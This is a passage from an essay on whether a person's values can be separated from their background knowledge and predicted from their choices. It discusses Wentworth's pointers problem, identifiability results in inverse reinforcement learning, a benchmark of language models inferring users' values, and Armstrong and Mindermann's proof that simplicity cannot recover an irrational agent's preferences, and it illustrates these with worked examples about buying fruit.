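In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009), Wei Dai, who appeared in the 2012 thread as the believer in high-fidelity value sharing, asked why preferences should divide into beliefs and values at all. He noted that people treat the two very differently. Someone extrapolating a person's preferences may feel free to correct mistaken beliefs, but treat the person's values with much more respect. Yet Vladimir Nesov had pointed out that any preferences described by a probability function and a scale of values can also be described by two probability functions, and that one can mix these until it's unclear which holds the beliefs. Wei Dai thought the familiar division might be an accident of human evolution.

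He also asked why the division works as well as it does. It relies on a condition called *independence*, under which what someone wants to happen in one possible outcome doesn't depend on what would have happened in the others. In a familiar sort of counterexample, an aunt has one pint of berries and two nephews. She doesn't mind which boy gets the berries, but she would much rather toss a coin than hand them to one. A list of how much she values each boy having them, combined with the odds, can't predict that preference. Adding "got them fairly" as an outcome repairs the list, but whoever adds it has to know why she wants the coin toss.

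The commenters under that post discussed how the division applies to a dog that barks, gets poked with a hot poker, and then barks less. One commenter said that the dog now values barking less. Another replied that its values had not changed, since it still wants to avoid pain, and that it had only learned what follows a bark. The first answered that some connections in the dog's brain had probably just weakened, so it takes more to make the dog bark, and that this is neither a belief nor a value.

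The two accounts suggest different predictions if the poker visibly disappears. A dog that has only learned what follows a bark should start barking again once it sees the danger is gone, while a dog that no longer likes barking should stay quiet. But weakened connections might recover slowly, in which case the dog's behaviour would fall between these predictions.

A suggestion in the same comments gives the division a practical purpose. People who share as many of their starting beliefs as possible, and attribute their differences to values, can inform each other efficiently, because one can report a conclusion about berries without giving all the evidence for it. On this view, the encyclopedia contains whatever Ruth and her reader can trust each other about, and her file contains the rest. This fits the rule about stating the receiver's knowledge, but it makes the boundary depend partly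 on who is talking to whom.

### Ends and means

Some of Ruth's wants change when she learns something new, and others rarely do. Suppose she prefers the taste of mulberries to blackberries, but she chooses blackberries because she has high blood pressure and has heard that they lower it. She wants blackberries as a means to better health. If she stops believing the claim, she will stop choosing them, but she will want to be healthy just as much as before.

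The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in a discussion of Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, gives a formula that keeps the two apart:

Des(A) = Σ V(w) P(w | A), summed over all worlds w

Des(A) is how desirable an option A is to Ruth. Each w is a complete way the world might be, P(w | A) is how likely she thinks w is if A comes about, and V(w) is how much she would value w. Schwarz calls V her *basic values*. Her opinion of a bowl of berries can depend on which way she thinks it is likelier to come about, but her opinion of a complete world can't, because a complete world can come about in only one way.

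For simplicity, suppose only two worlds matter when Ruth eats blackberries. She values the world where they lower her blood pressure at 10 and the world where they don't at 2. She values mulberries at 4 in either world. If she thinks both worlds are equally likely, blackberries have an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, so she chooses them. Then her doctor tells her about a disappointing trial, and she lowers the chance that they work to 10 per cent. This reduces the expected value of blackberries to 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so she goes back to mulberries. Knowing that she prefers blackberries is enough to predict her choice only until the appointment, but knowing her basic values and her current beliefs is enough to predict it both before and after.

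Nobody could write out V in full, because there are even more complete worlds than rows in the table of every answer. A usable file can only list things like "good health" and "a mild taste". We can check whether Ruth wants one of these as an end by asking her to imagine it without its usual results. If she wouldn't want a pay rise that she could never spend, she wants a pay rise as a means. The answer may change over time. In Sotala's account, people come to value situations for their own sake because they found reward in them, so a man who took up running to lose weight may keep running after he has lost it.

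Identifying a person's ends is useful even if the only goal is to predict their preferences. Paul de Font-Reaulx points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2023) that people care about much more than their actions can show, so a system that learns from actions must predict the rest from a limited sample. He calls this the value generalisation problem. Someone who knows that Ruth wants lower blood pressure, and knows the relevant medical facts, can make a fair guess about her attitude to salt or a new pill without having seen her choose either.

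### What a want refers to

A file that lists a person's ends must describe them in terms the reader can connect to the world. Suppose Amir's file says he wants something "tart", but the encyclopedia gives only the acid and sugar content of each berry. A berry with more acid can taste less tart if it also has more sugar, so the reader needs to know which combinations of the two taste tart to Amir. It is hard to say whether that information is background knowledge about berries or part of Amir's values.

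The alignment researcher John Wentworth described a general form of this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He argues that human values depend mostly on *latent variables* in people's own models of the world, which are things they infer from what they see and hear but don't observe directly. Trees and cars are latent variables, since only light reaches the eye, and so is another person's happiness. A mother wants her son to actually be happy. His smile is only evidence of that, and she would not be satisfied if someone merely made her think he was happy.

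Wentworth imagines an AI that learns what a man wants by showing him pictures of possible worlds and asking him to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is under way in an obscure country, but the pictures don't show it, so he ranks that world about the same as one without a genocide. He ranks worlds low when their pictures show news reports of mass graves, so the AI may conclude that he objects to genocide only when it gets into the news. The AI could then predict his next thousand rankings very well and still be wrong about his values, because he ranks the worlds by what he believes is happening in them but cares about what is actually happening.

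Choices also fail to reveal preferences about things a person can't affect. A woman may care whether strangers on another continent are happy, but if nothing she does affects them, her choices won't show it, however well she reasons. Under the predictive definition, we can still ask what she would prefer if she could affect them, so her answers to hypothetical questions count as evidence along with her choices.

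Wentworth's most awkward example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. Suppose a widow puts out a bowl of blackberries every autumn for her husband's ghost. A neighbour who knows what she believes and wants can easily predict this. It is harder to work out what she would want if she knew the facts. If we keep her values but replace her beliefs with accurate ones, her wish for his ghost to be content no longer refers to anything. Wentworth concludes that an AI trying to help such a person is stuck, because her model of the world may be wrong and the AI's own model may not include the things she cares about.

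One reply is that this happens all the time and does little harm. In a LessWrong discussion of which values are stable under ontology shifts (changes in what people think the world is made of), a commenter observed that nobody stopped valuing people on learning that people are collections of atoms, and that they kept valuing the same things under a new description. The commenter took this as a reason to think that real values always survive such changes. That seems too strong, because the widow's word refers to nothing, while "people" still refers to the same neighbours and children as before.

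Another reply, from a commenter on Demski's post, is that the widow may have had other reasons all along. People who light incense for ghosts may also do it because their neighbours do, or because they like incense. A predictor could look for such reasons by finding out whether she would put out the bowl in a town where no one would see it, or whether she would mind if somebody else did it for her. If she has other reasons, some of the information in her file remains after the encyclopedia is taken into account.

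Demski reworked the example to remove that escape. In his version, almost everyone in a community tries to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy, and gives this as the reason to be honest, work hard and not murder relatives. If they learned that there were no ghosts, they might keep all these values and drop the explanation. They might drop every value they had explained by ghosts and keep only things like pleasure and beauty. Or they might sort through their values, trying to work out which ones they would have come to hold anyway.

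Demski concedes that this isn't a great problem if they already have a settled way of responding to the news, since a good enough predictor could learn it. It is harder when someone would respond in some way but doesn't trust that response and would want to think for a long time first. A predictor might correctly forecast the widow's first reaction, but she might say in advance that it shouldn't count. Her file would then need to include how she would want to revise the rest of it, which she may not be able to say.

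### Values that run through the whole mind

This section has so far treated values and background knowledge as distinct but hard to separate. Robin Hanson questioned whether they are distinct at all in a large mind. He raised this doubt, mentioned in the 2012 thread, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a blog post about a paper by Carl Shulman on software copies of human brains. As Hanson read him, Shulman thought a mind's values would fit in a fairly small, unchanging file. Such a file would take little storage, so every part of a very large mind could have the same one.

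Hanson objected that when the parts of a large system adapt to different local circumstances, their values may diverge along with everything else about them, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources. For example, a supermarket chain's fruit buyer who has been responsible for limiting waste for ten years knows which growers send firm berries, and he has also come to care about firmness more than flavour. He acquired the knowledge and the preference together, and head office has no written record of either.

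Hanson offered this as a doubt and did not try to prove it. His comparison of teams with nations is about the difficulty of keeping many parts in agreement, and it bears less directly on whether one person's values can be separated from her knowledge.

The essay *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) makes the more radical proposal that a value "is constituted by everything else in the mind". It calls this *diasystemic*, a term that *Endo-, Dia-, Para-, and Ecto-Systemic Novelty* (2023) introduced for new understanding that consists of many small changes throughout a mind. Such understanding is more like a change in a language's grammar, which affects many sentences, than like the addition of a new word.

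Friendship is the essay's first example. Part of being someone's friend is noticing her in the street sooner than one would notice an acquaintance, and part is having skills and habits that work better when she is there. These support each other. If two friends have drifted apart, seeing each other may be enough to revive the friendship. In the essay's thought experiment, somebody deletes all of a person's "mere models" of the friend. The person might still feel warmth on meeting her, but it could soon fade, with none of their old ways of being together to draw the person back in.

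The second example is picking up some blueberries. The person has learned how to spot and pick them, and remembers where the nearest ones are. *Ah Motiva 2* answers the objection that all this merely serves a deeper desire by arguing that nobody can like blueberries without knowing what they are, and that people find this out by looking at and handling them. A value has to refer to something, and people use their eyes and hands to establish what it refers to. This is close to Wentworth's point, but the argument starts from inside the mind.

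The argument is more convincing about how people come to like blueberries than about what liking them consists of. A man who loses both hands still likes blueberries, and will ask someone to pass the bowl. The essay allows for this, since it requires only that something serve the function that hands serve. But if one thing can replace another in that function without changing the preference, a predictor can often ignore which one is serving it.

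The essay concedes that a more cleanly designed mind might keep its values separate. It claims with confidence only that human values are spread out at present, and even that may be partly temporary. For example, someone could write down that so-and-so is a good friend and keep the note in a trusted place, and the note might fix the value more firmly than scattered habits do.

It also describes a value that is not spread out in this way. A citizen who wants parliament to settle public questions has a value that can be stated in one line and involves little of her mind. Her preferences can still be hard to predict. If she wants whatever tax on fruit parliament would choose after a proper debate, the predictor may have to work through the debate to find out what she wants, so nearly all the difficulty is in the background knowledge.

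If Hanson's doubt and the essay's claim are both right, nobody could extract Ruth's values from her brain without also extracting her knowledge. The predictive definition doesn't require this separation, provided it names a receiver, because it depends on what that receiver needs to be told. "Wants the tarter one" helps Amir's host whether Amir's brain stores that preference in one place or spreads it across everything he knows about fruit. The description might still be short if it covers a limited matter and the receiver is well informed.

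We could no longer assume that the file of a person's values stays the same when their knowledge changes. Ruth's basic values stayed the same after she heard the news about blackberries. But suppose Amir trains as a chef and learns to taste ten kinds of tartness where he used to taste one. He now wants some of them and dislikes others, and nobody could have predicted which from his old file, even with an encyclopedia. One can test whether a file still works after learning by writing it first, letting the person learn something, and then checking whether the old file and the new beliefs predict their choices. A failure could mean that the learning changed what the person wants or that the file was incomplete from the start, so it would take several such tests to tell which.

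The file would also grow as it covered more conditions. Each new one could involve another habit or memory that is part of the value, until the file held most of what Ruth knows. Copying a whole mind, the method Wei Dai was thinking of, avoids having to separate values from background knowledge because it leaves nothing out.

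## Choosing the conditions under which preferences must be predicted

Anyone who can't copy Ruth's whole mind has to decide which conditions a file on her values should cover. The 2012 definition requires accurate predictions under a wide range of conditions. Without a wide range, a file could pass by predicting what Ruth buys at one stall in one month, and anything that happened to match those purchases would count as her values. If the range included every possible condition, nobody could finish testing the file. Someone has to pick a range in between, and that choice affects what the file must contain.

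### When taste and price point the same way

Suppose Ruth buys a pint of fruit every day from a stall that sells mulberries and blackberries. She samples each and scores its taste out of ten. Fruit in season is better and more plentiful, so on the first four days the tastier berry is also the cheaper one.

| Day | Mulberries | Blackberries | "Wants taste" predicts | "Wants to save money" predicts | Ruth buys |
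|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Taste 8, $3 | Taste 5, $4 | Mulberries | Mulberries | Mulberries |
| Tuesday | Taste 4, $5 | Taste 7, $3 | Blackberries | Blackberries | Blackberries |
| Wednesday | Taste 9, $2 | Taste 6, $4 | Mulberries | Mulberries | Mulberries |
| Thursday | Taste 5, $4 | Taste 6, $3 | Blackberries | Blackberries | Blackberries |
| Friday | Taste 8, $5 | Taste 5, $3 | Mulberries | Blackberries | Mulberries |

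The accounts "wants taste" and "wants to save money" both predict every purchase Ruth makes from Monday to Thursday. A hundred more days like these would leave them tied, because a choice can favour one account over another only if they predict different choices. On Friday the better-tasting berry costs more, and Ruth buys it anyway. "Wants taste" has now predicted all five purchases, and "wants to save money" has predicted four.

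Suppose the predictor starts with even odds on the two accounts and thinks Ruth acts out of character one time in ten. The odds are still even on Thursday night. Friday's purchase was 90 per cent likely if she wants taste and 10 per cent likely if she wants to save money, so the odds become nine to one for taste.

"Wants taste" is still possible, but so are many accounts on which Ruth cares about both taste and money. Let w be the most she would pay for one extra point of taste. If "wants to save money" is right, w is zero, and if "wants taste" is right, w has no limit. On Friday she paid $2 more for three extra points, so w is at least about 67 cents. If mulberries were one point better than blackberries on Saturday and cost $1 more, and she bought the blackberries, w would be at most $1 and neither simple account would be right.

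### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning* study how to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, and have worked out mathematically when two goals can be told apart. At each step, the agent is in some state s, such as being at home, takes an action a, moves to a next state s′ and earns a reward. It tries to maximize its total reward. Later rewards count for less because each reward is multiplied by γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, once for every earlier step. The *environment* is everything except the reward, including where each action leads, so it corresponds to the condition in Ruth's case.

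Behaviour in a single environment never fully determines the reward. A constant reward is consistent with any behaviour, because an agent that gets the same reward whatever it does has no reason to prefer one action to another. Less obviously, optimal behaviour stays the same if we add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, where Φ (phi) assigns any number we like to each state.

For example, let Φ be 0 for Ruth's home and 10 for the fruit stall, and let γ be 0.9. Walking to the stall adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 to her reward. Walking home adds 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, which counts as −9 because it comes one step later, so the round trip adds nothing. If she stays at the stall forever instead, each further step adds −1, for a discounted total of −9. Whatever she does, the discounted additions sum to minus the Φ of the state where she started, so they can't change which plan is best. We therefore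 can't tell from a record of her walks whether she loves arriving at the stall and hates leaving it, or is indifferent to both.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much one environment leaves open. Their agent chooses better actions more often than worse ones, but not always. They write π(a|s) for the probability that it takes action a in state s, λ for how random its choices are, and T(s′|s, a) for the chance that the action leads to s′. They prove that an observer can pick any function v of the states, and the reward

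f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′), summed over all next states s′

will produce exactly the behaviour observed. Here v(s) is the total the agent expects from s onwards, including a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The last two terms are the same addition as before, with Φ equal to −v, averaged over the places where the action might lead.

Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With ten states and three actions, the observer has 30 rewards to find. The agent's behaviour provides only 20 independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves ten rewards that could take any value, one for each state.

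These rewards all predict the same behaviour in the original environment, so the differences between them matter only when the environment changes. Cao and colleagues compare this problem to one the economist Robert Lucas warned about. People's decision rules change when government policy does, so a model fitted to their behaviour under the old policy can fail under the new one.

### What more environments can settle

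*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that most early work inferred rewards from one fixed environment. Even researchers who used several mainly wanted to imitate behaviour in those environments, not to predict it in new ones. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) instead lets the observer choose the environments.

They set aside one ambiguity as harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change what the agent does in any environment, just as it makes no difference whether Ruth counts in dollars or cents. They wanted to remove the ambiguity that arises when an environment doesn't test the difference between two rewards. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may want only x, or it may also want square y a little. The observer moves the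 walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four, and the agent goes to y. Like Friday's prices, the new maze tests a difference that the earlier conditions didn't.

Amin and Singh prove that a small number of experiments will reveal the reward to any precision if the observer can build any environment from a given set of states. The observer offers the agent states in pairs and keeps the winners until the best is left, then finds the worst in the same way. For every other state, the agent can either stay there for certain or take a gamble between the best and the worst. The observer adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. Suppose mulberries are Ruth's favourite fruit and gooseberries her least favourite. If she is indifferent between blackberries for certain and a 70 per cent chance of mulberries with a 30 per cent chance of gooseberries, blackberries score 0.7 on a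 scale from 0 to 1.

One environment can contain many of these comparisons, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 21 experiments are enough: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and seven to adjust the odds.

This result assumes that the reward depends only on which state the agent is in, that the agent always acts optimally, and that the observer sees what it would do in every state. Amin and Singh thought it unrealistic that an observer could control where every action leads, so they also studied one who can only move the walls of a ten-by-ten maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. Even the best of the many methods they tried that used a single maze had an error above 5. They also proved that an observer who always picks the next maze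 to rule out as many of the remaining rewards as possible needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible plan.

Cao and colleagues need just two environments, because their agent sometimes takes the second-best action, and how often it does so shows how much worse that action is. They prove that an observer can determine the reward, up to an added constant, if the same reward applies in both environments and the environments differ enough in where actions lead or in how heavily the agent discounts the future. The observer must also know the agent's behaviour, its degree of randomness and both environments exactly. If the environments are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

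Their proof also assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action, not on the next state. Cao and colleagues discuss a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and others, who showed that if the reward may depend on the next state too, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) leaves the best behaviour unchanged wherever actions lead, as long as γ stays the same. Moving walls would then never reveal the added term. People care about how things turn out as well as what they do, so the proof's assumption is doubtful for Ruth. It is also doubtful that an observer would know how randomly she chooses, or which of her choices are mistakes.

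These theorems suggest that two conditions in which Ruth's choices have very different consequences can be more informative than a thousand ordinary trips to the stall, but they don't establish how many conditions a file on her needs.

### What language models infer from tied choices

If a predictor has seen Ruth's purchases only from Monday to Thursday, it has to guess what she will buy on Friday, and its guess shows which kind of account it uses by default. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests large language models in this way.

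The researchers showed each model 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user between two AI tools. The user always preferred the same combination of a deep value and a shallow feature. For example, the user might always pick a tool that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that is just and uses informal language. They then swapped the features and asked the model whether this user would choose a tool that avoids harm but uses informal language or one that is just but uses formal language. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value, so random guessing would score 0.50.

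The deep values were six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as repairing past wrongs, and five values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, such as tradition and security. The researchers used crowdworkers' ratings to choose 20 pairs of shallow features. They first asked nine models a plain question, then tried explicitly telling them to follow the deeper value and, separately, asking them to reason step by step.

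| Model | Plain question | Told to follow the value | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

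The average for the plain question was 0.30, and every model scored below chance. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Showing 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference, which is expected when every example fits both accounts equally well. The models followed some values more than others, scoring 0.51 for tradition and 0.42 for universalism (concern for all people and for nature).

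These scores measure the models' default when nothing separated a value from a style, and these models usually predicted the choice that matched the style. The scores don't measure accuracy, because the imaginary user never makes the Friday choice and both answers fit everything the model has seen. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction, and that they made the tie perfect on purpose, as a worst case.

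That default could do harm. In the researchers' example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant that mistakenly learned that the patient prefers family doctors would recommend only them, even when the patient needs a specialist.

The low scores are harder to excuse when the researchers told the models to follow the value. The models did well when they also knew which value each option represented, so they seem to struggle to work out the value from examples. In a related check, people predicted the user's choice 91 per cent of the time, but the researchers had told them what the user valued, so this isn't a human score on the same task. The newest models in the table date from April 2025, and developers have released several generations since, so the scores may not hold for current models.

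A better default would help, but a predictor wouldn't need one if the examples included a choice like Friday's. Whoever collects evidence about Ruth can look for features that always go together in her past choices, then offer her options that have some of those features without the others.

### Values that people never get to act on

People have preferences about options that will never come up. De Font-Reaulx described this as the value generalisation problem, using the example of a scorpion in his bedroom. He would hate to find one there, but he never has, so nothing he has done shows this preference. He is just as confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, a stranger to him, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either.

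One approach is to use statistics about other people, as Spotify does when it predicts whether someone will like a band they have never heard. De Font-Reaulx doubts that this will work for very personal situations, or for new technologies and catastrophes that nobody has yet experienced. He proposes inferring people's values from their other values instead. If o is an outcome and x₁ to xₙ are the further outcomes it might affect,

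V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ), summed over all the xᵢ

V(o) is how much the person values o overall, and r(o) is how much they value it for its own sake. Impact(o, xᵢ) is how much o changes the expected value of what happens with xᵢ, according to the person's beliefs.

In his example, Miriam wants a flu vaccine because she wants to avoid flu. Suppose she values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes the vaccine would reduce her risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. The expected value is −5 with the vaccine and −20 without it, so the impact is 15. If she also dislikes needles, with r = −4, the vaccine is worth 11 to her. A predictor can expect her to get vaccinated without ever having seen her at a clinic. If she learns that she is already immune, the impact falls to zero and she has no reason to go. An observer who had concluded from earlier visits that she finds vaccination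 rewarding in itself would wrongly expect her to go.

De Font-Reaulx also reasons in the other direction, from Miriam's vaccination to her wish to avoid flu. This inference is less secure because her employer may require the vaccine. In that case, a wish to avoid flu and a wish to keep her job would both predict that she gets vaccinated, just as taste and price both predicted the choice at the stall. To tell the two wishes apart, someone would have to find out whether she still gets vaccinated in a year when her employer drops the rule.

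The scorpion example is also easier than most. Nearly everyone would object to a scorpion, so the standard observer could predict the objection without any file. Whether Ruth would want to live to 150 is harder to predict, because people disagree about that. The formula derives the value of means from the value of ends, but an observer still has to learn how much Ruth values each end for itself. De Font-Reaulx's argument supports the claim that an observer who knows a person's ends and beliefs can skip many conditions that involve only means. This is more modest than his own conclusion, which is that the structure of people's values makes them predictable over arbitrary outcomes.

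### The way of asking

For outcomes that have never happened, the usual way to check a prediction is to ask the person, and their answer can depend on how someone puts the question. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated this with bets in 1971. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott later used pairs like the following:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
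|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35 in 36 to win $4 | 1 in 36 to lose $1 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11 in 36 to win $16 | 25 in 36 to lose $1.50 | $3.85 |

When people choose between playing a safe bet and a long shot, many take the safe bet. But when they name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, many of the same people ask more for the long shot. Psychologists call it a *preference reversal* when people's prices suggest the opposite preference from their choices. Grether and Plott suspected that it came from careless answers to questions with nothing at stake, but it persisted when they paid people according to their decisions. Lichtenstein and Slovic also found it among gamblers playing for their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

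A common explanation is that people focus more on the amounts of money when setting a price and more on the chance of winning when choosing. A predictor with a single ranking of the bets will therefore be wrong about one of the two answers. The predictive definition can accommodate this because how the question is asked is part of the condition. Someone can prefer the safe bet when choosing and the long shot when pricing without contradicting themselves, just as Ruth can prefer one berry for eating and another for cakes. This does not settle whether either answer expresses what the person really values.

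Ruth's file doesn't have to list both answers for every pair of bets. If most people give more weight to the prize when they set a price, the background knowledge can include that rule. But the test has to include both ways of asking, because otherwise nobody would find out if the rule were missing.

### From general values to particular situations

Another way of asking is to use a questionnaire about someone's values in general, but its results give little information about particular situations. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to create a dataset called Re3Culture. The participants filled in a standard questionnaire that scores Schwartz's ten basic values, which include conformity and self-direction. They also picked concrete questions that people in their culture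 face, on topics such as family and work. For each question, they ranked the values that mattered and wrote an answer. A language model then translated the values they named into Schwartz's ten.

The questionnaire on general values correctly predicted which of two values, such as conformity and self-direction, a person would put first in a particular situation about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. On questions with even odds, that accuracy reduces average surprise by less than 0.003 bits. The questionnaire did contain some information about the individual, because it predicted better than the questionnaires of people with very different answers.

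The order of the values also changed with the topic. On questions about law, rights and social justice, participants gave conformity an average weight of 0.201 and self-direction 0.153. On questions about personal life choices, they gave conformity 0.115 and self-direction 0.361. A file containing only "values independence more than fitting in" would therefore mislead a predictor about many people's views on the law.

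The figure of 53 per cent may be an underestimate of the connection between general and particular values. The questionnaire has only 21 items for ten values, and any mistakes the language model made in translating would tend to push the result towards chance. The participants also chose their own topics, so the difference between law and life choices could partly come from different people answering. But it would take a lot of error to hide a strong connection, and participants' priorities were most alike within the same culture and topic. How someone thinks about family is probably a better guide to their answer to another family question than to a question about work.

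Yao and colleagues found a further problem in an existing collection of conversations in which people had compared replies from AI systems and explained their preferences. They examined just the conversations about values or controversial subjects, but only 11.4 per cent of the explanations mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7 per cent mentioned helpfulness. Someone may prefer a reply because it matches their values or just because it is more useful, and we can't tell which from the preference alone.

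### Who the person is talking to

Who a person is with can matter too. In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) studied how the values people express change from one relationship to another. Eighteen people gave them 79 chat logs, each with one person or group, such as a parent, a friend or a team at work. A language model rated each conversation for Schwartz's ten values, and the researchers combined the ratings into a profile for each relationship.

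The researchers kept some conversations out of the profiles and had a program match each one to the relationship whose profile it most resembled. The program was right 36.8 per cent of the time, compared with 23.0 per cent by chance, and it beat chance for 16 of the 18 people. Before seeing any results, the participants had said whether they showed more of a given value in one relationship than in another. Their non-neutral answers matched the direction of the difference the system found 71.2 per cent of the time. The researchers had asked about the largest differences the system found for each person, so agreement on smaller ones could well be lower.

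Koo and colleagues measured what they call *demonstrated values*, the values someone expresses in a particular relationship, and they don't treat any one profile as more authentic than another. A profile may reflect what a chat is for. One participant scored high on achievement in a group that talked only about finishing video games as fast as possible. Another scored higher on power and lower on benevolence in a project he led than in one where he was an ordinary member. The system also treated some jokes as literal statements, and it had no access to phone calls, which some participants used for anything important. Most participants were young and university-educated, and all participants chose which chats to share.

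The system rated what people wrote, not what they chose, so the study doesn't show that they would make different choices in different company. But it does give a good reason to check. For example, Ruth might let her mother pick the restaurant but argue with her sister about it. A predictor who had only seen her with her sister would wrongly expect her to argue with her mother too.

### Rules for a test set

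A *held-out choice* is one that the tester keeps back from the predictor and uses only to check its predictions. The easiest way to get some is to hold out a random tenth of Ruth's recorded choices. But if 100 of those choices are gifts, the predictor will have seen about 90 of them before the test. It can then predict the rest well by copying what she usually gives, even if nothing in her file explains why she gives it.

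A test reveals more if it holds out a whole kind of condition. For example, the predictor sees Ruth buying fruit, making jam and eating dinner, but no gifts, and then must predict what she gives people. If it succeeds, the information in her file is useful for predicting a new kind of choice. If it fails, the file doesn't yet capture her values about gifts, though perhaps nothing else she does could have revealed them. Her file can then include information about gifts, and the next test should hold out a different kind of condition.

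Conditions can be sorted by more than purpose. The evidence on price, topic, company and the way of asking suggests holding out each of these in turn, such as every choice Ruth makes with her mother or every answer she gives as a price. The test should also include some choices like Friday's, where the most plausible rival accounts of her values predict different things.

The tester should fix the kinds of conditions before anyone sees the results, or the author of a weak file could drop the conditions where it fails. Which kinds make sense also depends on what the file is for. A baker who will only make cakes for Ruth doesn't need to know what she would pay for a bet. A claim to have captured her values should therefore state the range of conditions it covers, such as fruit for eating, baking and giving, at ordinary prices, alone or with family.

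Finally, the tester should report a separate result for each kind. Suppose the test has 900 purchases and 100 gifts, and the predictor gets 90 per cent of the purchases right but only 40 per cent of the gifts. Its overall score is 85 per cent, but someone who used the file to choose between two presents for Ruth would do worse than if they chose at random.

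## Deciding which predicted choices express values

A file on Ruth could pass all of these tests and still contain things that few people would call her values. A perfect predictor foresees slips as well as considered choices, so if Ruth always picks up the wrong jar when she is in a hurry, a good file on her includes that. A heavy drinker's file has to include his craving for whisky, even if he hates having it. Amir's host had to know that Amir mistakenly believed mulberries were tarter to predict that he would take them. The 2012 definition counts whatever helps an observer predict someone's preferences as value information, so it seems to count slips, addictions and confusions as values.

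The obvious remedy is to separate the choices that express a person's values from the mistakes, but we may never be able to do this just by watching people choose, no matter how long we watch.

### Three explanations of one habit

Suppose Martin refuses cake every morning at work and eats it every evening at home. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model behaviour like his as the product of two things. A *reward function* gives each action in each situation a score for how much the person wants it. A *planner* is whatever turns those wants into actions, including the person's biases and weaknesses. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both. Here are three ways to do it for Martin:

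| Explanation | Scores in the morning | Scores in the evening | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| His wants change during the day | Refuse 1, eat 0 | Refuse 0, eat 1 | Always takes the higher score |
| He wants to be healthy but is weak in the evening | Refuse 1, eat 0 | Refuse 1, eat 0 | Takes the higher score in the morning and the lower in the evening |
| He is perfectly perverse | Refuse 0, eat 1 | Refuse 1, eat 0 | Always takes the lower score |

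All three predict that Martin refuses in the morning and eats in the evening, so ten more years of this habit would not distinguish between them.

"Wants taste" and "wants to save money" were also tied at the fruit stall, until a day when they predicted different purchases. Observing Martin under more conditions can't break the tie between explanations of his behaviour, because anyone can adjust the planner or the scores to fit what he does. Suppose he starts locking the cake in a cupboard at noon and giving his wife the key. Most people would conclude that he wants to be healthy and doesn't trust himself. But someone who thinks his wants change can say that at noon he wants an evening without cake. Someone who thinks he is perverse can say that he wants the cake within reach and, as usual, does the opposite of what he wants.

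Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. They prove it in one line by choosing the planner that ignores the reward function and produces the behaviour. Martin's behaviour would fit such a planner even if he wanted nothing at all.

This matters a good deal to Martin's wife if she wants to do what is best for him, though not to someone who only wants to know how much cake to buy. Suppose that keeping cake in the house is worth 1 to him if he really wants it and −1 if he doesn't, and that the scores for banning it are the reverse. If she picks wrongly, he ends up 2 points worse off than he could have been. If she tosses a coin, the average score is 0, so she expects to fall 1 point short whatever he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result of this kind, that whatever a helper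 does, there is some reward function on which it is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. So a helper who assumes nothing about what people want can't find a safe policy by being cautious.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, and the perverse Martin looks needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann tested that intuition by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that states it.

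Anyone who has a complete explanation of Martin can work out his behaviour by running the planner on the reward function, which takes very little extra code. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. That program becomes an explanation if we add a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the program does and 0 to everything else, and a planner that picks the highest score. The result is the explanation in which Martin's wants change during the day, and since it is hardly longer than the program, it is about as short as an explanation can be.

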